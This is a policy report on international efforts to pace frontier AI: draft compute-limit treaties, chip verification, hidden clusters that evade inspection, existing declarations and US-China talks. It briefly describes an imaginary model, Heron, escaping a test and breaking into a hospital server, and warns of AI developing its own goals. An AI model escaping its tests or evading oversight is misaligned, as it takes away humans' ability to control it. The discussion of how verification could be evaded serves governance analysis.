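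The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they proposed no speed limit, agency or test for when pacing should begin. People who disagreed about all of these were therefore able to sign. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants the companies to design voluntary mechanisms before the government steps in. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), however, thought the statement should have openly mentioned stopping. The signatures are good evidence that people inside the companies want the option of a slowdown, but not that they agree on using it.

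The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) raises the obvious objection, among other criticisms, that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. Some of the signatories run the companies or their research. OpenAI had also just paused training of its own after the Hugging Face break-in, so a company can evidently stop for a while without collapsing.

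The usual argument against a company slowing down alone is that it would lose ground to less careful rivals. This argument is strong against a year-long slowdown but weak against a month-long one, particularly for a company in the lead. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Anyone who believes that has a reason to slow down before any treaty exists, which makes the argument harder to rely on.

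The companies could also act together. That month, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged them to coordinate on pacing in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). But competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, a problem that one OpenAI signatory raised. Only a government can remove that obstacle, so this part of the companies' request is hard to dismiss as an excuse.

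In its assessment of the statement, IFP argues that the risks are serious enough to prepare for, but that "pacing" is too vague to be a policy. It suggests deciding in advance which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous, and at what point. A company that reached that point would move chips and staff to safety research or to spreading existing AI. Pacing would then be less of a sacrifice than it sounds, since the chips would still be earning money or solving problems.

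### Four models from other fields

People who call for international control of AI often name an existing organisation as a model, and the organisations do quite different jobs.

| Model | What it does | What an AI version might do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons | Inspect data centres and chip factories | Computing power has far more ordinary uses than enriched uranium |
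| Civil aviation | Sets common safety standards, and countries can turn away airlines that fall short | Deny customers or cloud services to developers from countries with poor supervision | Doesn't reach a model that nobody sells |
| CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva | Lets governments share the cost and results of research | Build the most advanced AI in one joint laboratory | Becomes one more racer unless the others stop |
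| Montreal Protocol | Cuts production in stages and restricts trade in the chemicals with non-members | Lower limits on training in stages, and sell no AI chips to non-members | AI has no obvious equivalent of DuPont's substitute chemicals |

In the game, inspectors make cheating more likely to be detected, while trade measures and market access increase what a state would lose by cheating. A joint laboratory would give each state a share of the benefits, so that it has less reason to race. A treaty could combine several of these measures.

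The IAEA is the most popular comparison, partly because its inspectors already do much of what an AI treaty would need. They count declared material, visit sites, and use cameras and seals between visits. But AI inspectors would be harder to recruit. According to AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, inspectors of nuclear and chemical weapons earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior frontier AI engineer may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI inspectors would also need new procedures every year or two, whereas chemical inspectors can still use most of theirs from 1997.

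Nuclear inspection has also failed to stop some countries from building bombs. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined, left and built a bomb. The world has so far lived with nine nuclear-armed states, but an AI treaty with the same record would be a disaster if a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be fatal.

### What a detailed treaty would look like

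MIRI's researchers have written one of the most detailed drafts, the agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people go on using existing AI. Their limits depend on training compute:

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Report in advance, use only approved methods, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
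| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

Companies also couldn't use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. These limits are very strict. If the imaginary model Heron took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, it would be at 120 times the main limit. Other drafts are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four drafts that set a limit. The bans begin at 10^24 operations in one draft, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two. Heron would be illegal under the first two and would need a licence under the others.

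To keep anyone from training in secret, Scher and colleagues would require every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to sit in a declared and monitored building. The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023 and is used here as a unit of computing power. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. That many chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Member states would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above that limit. They could sell chips to each other under supervision, but normally not to countries outside the agreement, which gives those countries a reason to join.

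A council made up at first of only the United States and China would run the agreement, and a technical body would handle daily work. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's order, up to 20 times a year. But the council would have to be unanimous, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues partly make up for the veto by having both countries gather their own intelligence and receive everything the technical body learns.

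The draft also bans some research, and its writers say they regret this. They assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough for dangerous AI, and no one could monitor them all. So the ban would cover research into more efficient training of general-purpose models, training across many scattered clusters, and better AI chips, but not applications such as medical diagnosis. To enforce it, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and protect whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines 28 ways to check such a ban, some of them not yet ready. It would be very hard to detect a few people working out a new idea on a whiteboard.

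Punishment would begin with trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage or attack AI hardware, including in countries that never signed. The threat of an attack might deter a small state, but a threat to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe and would be extremely dangerous to carry out.

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaks of secrets and create powers that a government could abuse. They also say that the political will for it doesn't exist. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. The same draft would go much too far for someone worried mainly about hacking.

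### What inspectors could check

A treaty about training compute has to answer three practical questions: how many chips exist, where they are, and what they are doing.

Counting new chips is the easiest part, because so few companies can make them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90%. Koopmanschap and Barten add that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and that three firms make the special memory. Inspectors at a handful of factories could record almost every new chip before it shipped.

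Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. But only 15% of the chips have been traced to specific buildings through public sources, though that search looked only for the largest sites.

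A trusted server could help verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one thousandth of a second means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as novel, whereas video inspection of data centres is relatively established.

Inspectors could visit known data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but inspection takes a lot of people and can't provide continuous monitoring by itself. An inspector can count servers but can't tell by looking at them whether they are answering customers' questions or training a new model.

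Inspectors would check the operator's records against physical evidence. A company would report each training run, with its code, data and expected number of operations. Inspectors could rerun a random part of it to see whether they got the same result, and use meters on the power supply and network to detect undeclared work. Inspectors could also limit what the hardware can do. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would let a data centre serve customers but make a large training run impractical.

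Most of these tools aren't ready to use against a state that is trying to cheat. Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring inside the chips needs two to five more years of development. But Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that states could check rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They aren't making that effort now, since barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of verification, according to IFP.

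Secrecy also makes the rules harder to check. A company won't want a rival country's inspectors near its model weights, and an army will be even less willing to let them near its data centres. Researchers have suggested giving a trusted AI system access to the secret records, letting it report only whether the company broke the rules, and then wiping its memory. Both governments would have to trust that system, which is awkward when the reason for the treaty is that people can't yet be sure what AI will do.

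These methods check how much computing a developer does. A treaty that limited what models can do would need reliable tests of dangerous abilities, and according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), AI capabilities are still advancing faster than people can test them.

### Small clusters and better methods

Hidden chips are the weakest point in any such system. This table combines Scher and colleagues' figures for training time with Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of what satellites can detect.

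| Size in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | A very large site with its own power lines |
| 10,000 | A little over a day | Cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | About 4 months | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container |
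| 16 | 2 years | Nothing |

A lower limit on training compute is safer on paper but harder to enforce, because smaller sites can break it. Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 H100s if its owner isn't trying to hide it, but much smaller sites look like any other commercial building. A site with 1,000 H100s could break the MIRI draft's main limit in under two weeks. It would need over 30 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so a limit at that level would be much easier to police.

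Hidden training gets harder to detect every year because more efficient methods need fewer chips. Suppose training a dangerous model today takes 10,000 chips running for a month. If efficiency triples each year, then two years from now about 1,100 chips could do it in the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that efficiency grows sixfold each year, which would lower the number to about 280. Developers may also learn to train one model across many small sites connected by the internet, so that no single building looks suspicious. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail as training needs less compute. Tracking new chips and watching known ones would hold up better.

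If inspectors recorded every new chip from the day a treaty began, a cheating state would have only the chips it had hidden beforehand, and AI chips usually last only a few years. Starting early would leave fewer chips to hide and more time before training became efficient enough to make small clusters dangerous.

In the two-state game, even a 30% chance of detection can be enough to deter cheating if the sanction is worth more than about 3.3 points. But this holds only if others find out before the secret project succeeds and the cheater is still around to punish.

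### Starting with a few countries, or one

A treaty among nearly 200 countries would take years to negotiate, and most of them have no frontier developer. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and signed "Pacing the Frontier", thinks the United States and China would be enough to start. Scher and colleagues also start with those two, but think every country must eventually take part.

The countries that control the supply of chips could form another small group. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could refuse chips and equipment to anyone who rejected the rules. This would work better against a small state than against China, which already makes some AI chips and would have more reason to make them if the others cut it off.

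National rules can also do more than the two-state game suggests. With a lead of about eight months, American companies could spend several months on testing and security without falling behind. IFP believes tighter export controls and better protection against copying might stretch the lead to over two years in the best case. But a thief who stole the best model's weights could erase that lead overnight, so a country that plans to use its lead for safety has to guard the weights well.

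Much of what a treaty needs is also useful at home. IFP wants Congress to make companies disclose how they manage automated research, and to give CAISI, the federal testing unit, at least $84 million a year. It also proposes a pilot data centre that outsiders could fully verify, and contests in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements without getting caught. Even if no treaty followed, the government would understand its own companies better. Customs officials could also try using chip-location methods to catch smugglers before anyone relied on those methods to verify a rival power's compliance.

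Productive talks between Washington and Beijing have been harder to start. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says that at a 2024 meeting in Geneva, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the chip controls lifted. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practice on hacking, weapons and unreliable systems. The talks would exclude export controls and include technical experts from both sides.

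Carnegie also rejects trading chips for safety promises. That leaves American negotiators without the concession China has most clearly asked for. Tightening chip controls to extend the American lead could also make China even more suspicious of any proposal to freeze AI at its current level. Chinese leaders might still agree to limits if they came to see racing as dangerous to China itself. Technical talks are one of the few ways for each side to learn what the other believes.

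## What have governments agreed so far?

Governments have signed many texts about AI since 2023, but none limits how capable an AI system can be or provides for inspections of data centres. The table compares the main arrangements as of early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Members | Notable absentees | Duties | Means of checking | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention, 2024 | Signatories include the EU, US, UK, Canada and Japan | China, India | Protect human rights, assess risks, offer remedies | Governments report to a conference of members | Apparently short of the necessary ratifications in mid-2026 |
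| G7 Hiroshima Process, 2023 | The G7 and partner countries | China | None; a voluntary code for companies | Companies report on themselves | Active |
| AI summits, 2023–26 | 28 countries and the EU at the first, over 80 countries at the latest | US and UK refused to sign in 2025 | None for governments; 16 companies made safety promises | None | Four summits held |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | 40 experts on the panel; the Dialogue is open to every UN member | US opposed the panel's appointment | None | The panel reviews evidence, not compliance | Both exist |
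| Declaration on human control, September 2026 | Leaders of over 20 countries | US, China, France, UK, India, Japan | None | None | Published |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six governments and ten companies at first, later nine governments | US, China, Google, Meta | Political promises on testing, shutdown and alerts | Outside evaluators "where appropriate" | Open to new signatories |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | US and China | Everyone else | Exchange views, set up the channel | None | Agreed, but with no public rules for alerts |

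### The one treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. At least 16 countries and the EU have signed, but a government is bound by the treaty only once it ratifies it, which in the United States requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The convention takes effect about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It apparently had not met that requirement by mid-2026.

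Members would have to make sure public bodies, and companies acting for them, respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. They would also have to assess risks and give people a way to challenge decisions. For all other companies, a government can apply the same principles or choose "other appropriate measures", so it has a lot of freedom in how it treats private AI developers.

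The exemptions matter more for strong AI. The treaty doesn't cover national defence, and governments needn't apply it to their national security work. It also mostly excludes research on systems that aren't yet available for use, so Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, would be exempt at least during training. The treaty could help someone who lost their benefits because of a faulty program. But its drafters weren't trying to control a superintelligence, and it would do little to control one even if every country joined.

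### Codes and summits

The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, started the Hiroshima Process in May 2023 and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct that October. Under the code, companies should test advanced systems, reduce the risks they find and report on what their models can do. Since 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has published companies' own accounts of how they follow the code, but companies face no penalty if they don't submit one.

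The summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in declaring that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, made commitments that no government matched. They promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level.

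After Seoul, the summits moved away from safety. The first was called the AI Safety Summit, but Paris hosted an "Action" summit in February 2025 and New Delhi an "Impact" summit in February 2026. About 60 countries signed the Paris statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. More than 80, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi statement, which was easier to sign because it contained only voluntary measures.

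The summits produced a series of scientific reports led by Yoshua Bengio and a network through which governments' AI testing units compare methods. Both would be useful for a treaty, which would need agreed evidence and testers who already know each other.

### Two declarations in autumn 2026

On 21 September, after the summer's break-ins, the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a declaration that AI must stay under human direction and control. Leaders of more than 20 countries joined it, including those of Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia and South Africa. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, they asked for safety tests before deployment and independent evaluations, and proposed exploring an international oversight mechanism that would set common standards. France did not sign, but Le Monde Informatique notes that this does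 not necessarily mean it objected.

President Macron of France hosted a meeting on 9 November that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The list soon changed, and the copy on the Dutch government's site, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adds Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone but leaves out one company, Sakana AI. The Dutch copy also includes verification among the urgent needs, while the same passage in the Canadian copy doesn't mention it.

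Some of the promises are more specific than anything from the summits. Developers commit to being able to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". This commitment would cover Heron's escape from a test in August, which many existing laws would not. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers, and the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format.

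The main weakness is that signatories commit only to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Companies already have to obey the law in countries with demanding standards, and the promise requires very little of them elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States, which didn't sign and has no binding federal standard for frontier models. They must follow the EU's AI Act when they sell in Europe, but they already had to in October.

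*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is weak, and that it sets no shared limits on risk. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but his government did not sign. The United Kingdom wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (Libnanews, 2026). That would at least bring the subject to a forum that includes both the United States and China.

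### Guterres's deadline

The United Nations General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who each year report on the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to all governments. Neither body can make rules. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

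At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to go further and develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that "Power on this scale cannot go unaccountable" and that the framework should include common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

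The summit's host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados, said participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also wanted shared regional pools of AI chips. A safety treaty is more attractive to a country with no AI developer of its own if it also brings access to the technology, so a framework that offered only restrictions could lose much of this support.

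The companies are unlikely to agree on a response. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. President Trump warned on 19 November, before Guterres spoke, that regulation could hamper innovation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) treats his remarks as a rejection of global rules.

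Governments can reach some agreements within a year. The two narrow conventions after Chernobyl took about five months, while the pandemic treaty took more than three years. Anything the UN produces by November 2027 will probably be either narrow or non-binding. A General Assembly resolution wouldn't bind any country, and the United States and China can each veto a binding resolution in the Security Council.

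### What Washington and Beijing want

China has presented itself as a supporter of global rules. It published a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. Both proposals emphasise equal access for developing countries and a central role for the UN. They would give China more influence than it has in the G7 or the Council of Europe. Neither proposal limits how capable Chinese companies can make their AI.

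The Trump administration objects to international bodies governing AI and prefers to deal with Beijing directly. The two governments held their first AI dialogue under the present arrangement in September 2026, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi's state visit later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

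The channel is the most practical AI measure the two governments have agreed on, but most of its details are missing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't explain who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. Bessent also expected to discuss checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary listed neither.

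If Heron had got into a Chinese hospital's server in August, American officials might have warned Beijing that the intruder was a test gone wrong. But if they had thought a harmless break-in wasn't worth reporting, Chinese investigators might have traced it to an American company and concluded that it was espionage. EconoTimes cites an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Christopher LaRoche, who worries about this kind of mistake. He thinks the governments need shared criteria for alerts as well as a channel for sending them.

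Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's own short record of the meeting gives little more detail, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The military point isn't entirely new, because Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

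Trump spoke against global regulation one day and in favour of joint guardrails the next. The two positions are compatible if he wants a bargain between two governments that excludes the UN and everyone else. A limit on frontier AI could begin with those two countries, so his hostility to the UN doesn't by itself rule out an agreement, but no text has been published, which is a bigger problem.

Chinese officials may also be taking extreme risks more seriously. A few days before the meeting, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, warned that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But the article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own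 view. It is still useful to Washington as a sign, though an ambiguous one, that Beijing sees the danger.

### Chip controls, which only one side chose

The most forceful international measure is a US export rule, not an agreement between governments. In October 2022, less than two months before ChatGPT appeared, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. The rule also covers many chips that foreign factories, including TSMC's in Taiwan, make with American technology. Suppliers that break it risk heavy fines and prosecution.

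The department measures a chip's total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

The main threshold is a score of 4,800. Nvidia's A100, a leading chip of 2020, performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 312 × 16, or about 5,000. The H100 scores about 15,800. At first the rule applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips above a certain speed, so Nvidia sold China a version of the A100 with slower connections. The department dropped the data-speed condition in 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400.

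American officials can enforce these export controls without China's consent and without inspecting Chinese laboratories, because they can stop sellers from shipping the chips. But the controls only restrict who can buy computing power and don't regulate how safely anyone uses it. A careful Chinese developer faces the same restriction as a reckless one, while an American developer can buy as many chips as it can afford.

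Until recently the controls also did not cover computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. If that is right, the United States can slow a foreign developer considerably without a treaty.

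Besides lengthening the American lead, the chip controls could make an agreement with China easier to reach. The United States could offer to relax them, whereas China has less reason to negotiate over chips it can already buy.

Export controls can also make an agreement harder to reach. Beijing has accused Washington of following a "Cold War playbook" to hold back Chinese AI, according to NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). The dispute also threatens to overshadow the November meeting, according to Scott's *AI Chip Dispute And Expiring Trade Truce Cloud Trump's Shenzhen Summit* (2026). If the controls push China into making more of its own chips, verification will be much harder, because inspectors will have to count chips from factories that have never dealt with outsiders.

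The US government has weakened its case for the export controls by treating them as a source of money. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, which has a TPP about three times the threshold, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. Allowing sales for a fee makes it difficult to persuade anyone that the chip is too dangerous to export.

### Foundations or substitutes?

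The best argument for seeing these steps as foundations is that weak agreements have turned into strong ones before. The ozone convention of March 1985 mainly asked countries to cooperate on research and share information. It required no cuts in the production of ozone-depleting chemicals, but it gave governments a place to negotiate, and binding cuts followed two and a half years later. Something similar has already happened with AI within countries. Companies promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and sixteen months later California's SB 53 made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. Legislators found it easier to require what companies had already promised.

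Sceptics can point to the 1992 climate convention. Nearly every country joined and governments met every year, but global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose by more than half over the next three decades. Regular meetings can make a lack of progress harder to see. A leader under pressure after a break-in can sign a declaration the same month without passing a law or annoying an AI company, and that may be enough to relieve the pressure. Declarations also repeat earlier promises. Governments at Bletchley Park resolved to develop better ways of testing frontier models, and three years later the signatories in Paris were still committing to establish a common framework for testing.

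Some evidence supports both arguments, but for different kinds of rules. The voluntary texts have become a basis for law where a legislature was willing to use them, as in California and the EU. No legislature can bind both the United States and China, and nothing yet obliges either government to do more than talk. The ozone precedent is also weaker for an agreement between those two countries, because AI companies have no substitute product to profit from.

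The incident channel would be a good test of which reading is right. To make it resemble the Chernobyl notification convention, the two governments would have to define an incident, set a deadline for reporting it and name an office on each side that answers at any hour. This wouldn't require inspectors, slow down either country's companies or change the chip controls. If Washington and Beijing can't do this within the year Guterres has asked for, it will be hard to believe that their dialogue is leading to limits on AI itself.
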